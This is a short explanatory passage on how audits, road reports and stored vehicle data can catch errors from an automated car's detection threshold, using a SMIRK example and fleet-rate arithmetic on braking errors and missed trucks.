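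An audit still depends on the manufacturer's data and the auditor's knowledge. A company can have orderly procedures and still choose a poor threshold. SMIRK, for example, exceeded the false-alarm limit on new images at its carefully documented threshold of 0.448. If the auditor doesn't ask for tests over a range of thresholds, the safety case may contain results for only one value of t.

Operators can learn from road reports about errors that tests and audits missed, but some errors show up much faster than others. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day, if cars brake hard without cause once every 10,000 kilometres, the operator sees about 20 cases a day. If the update to t = 0.4 doubles that rate, the change is obvious within days, and the operator can go back to 0.5.

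If the fleet hit a missed truck once every 100 million kilometres at some higher threshold, the operator would wait 500 days on average for the first crash, and a single crash would not show that the threshold was responsible. Near misses are more frequent, but the operator can count them only if the software recognises them. When the detector discards a truck's box and the truck is in another lane, the car drives on normally and reports no event.

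The UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data. For investigators to replay a crash at other thresholds, the manufacturer has to save the discarded boxes and the value of t in use at the time, as well as the final object list.
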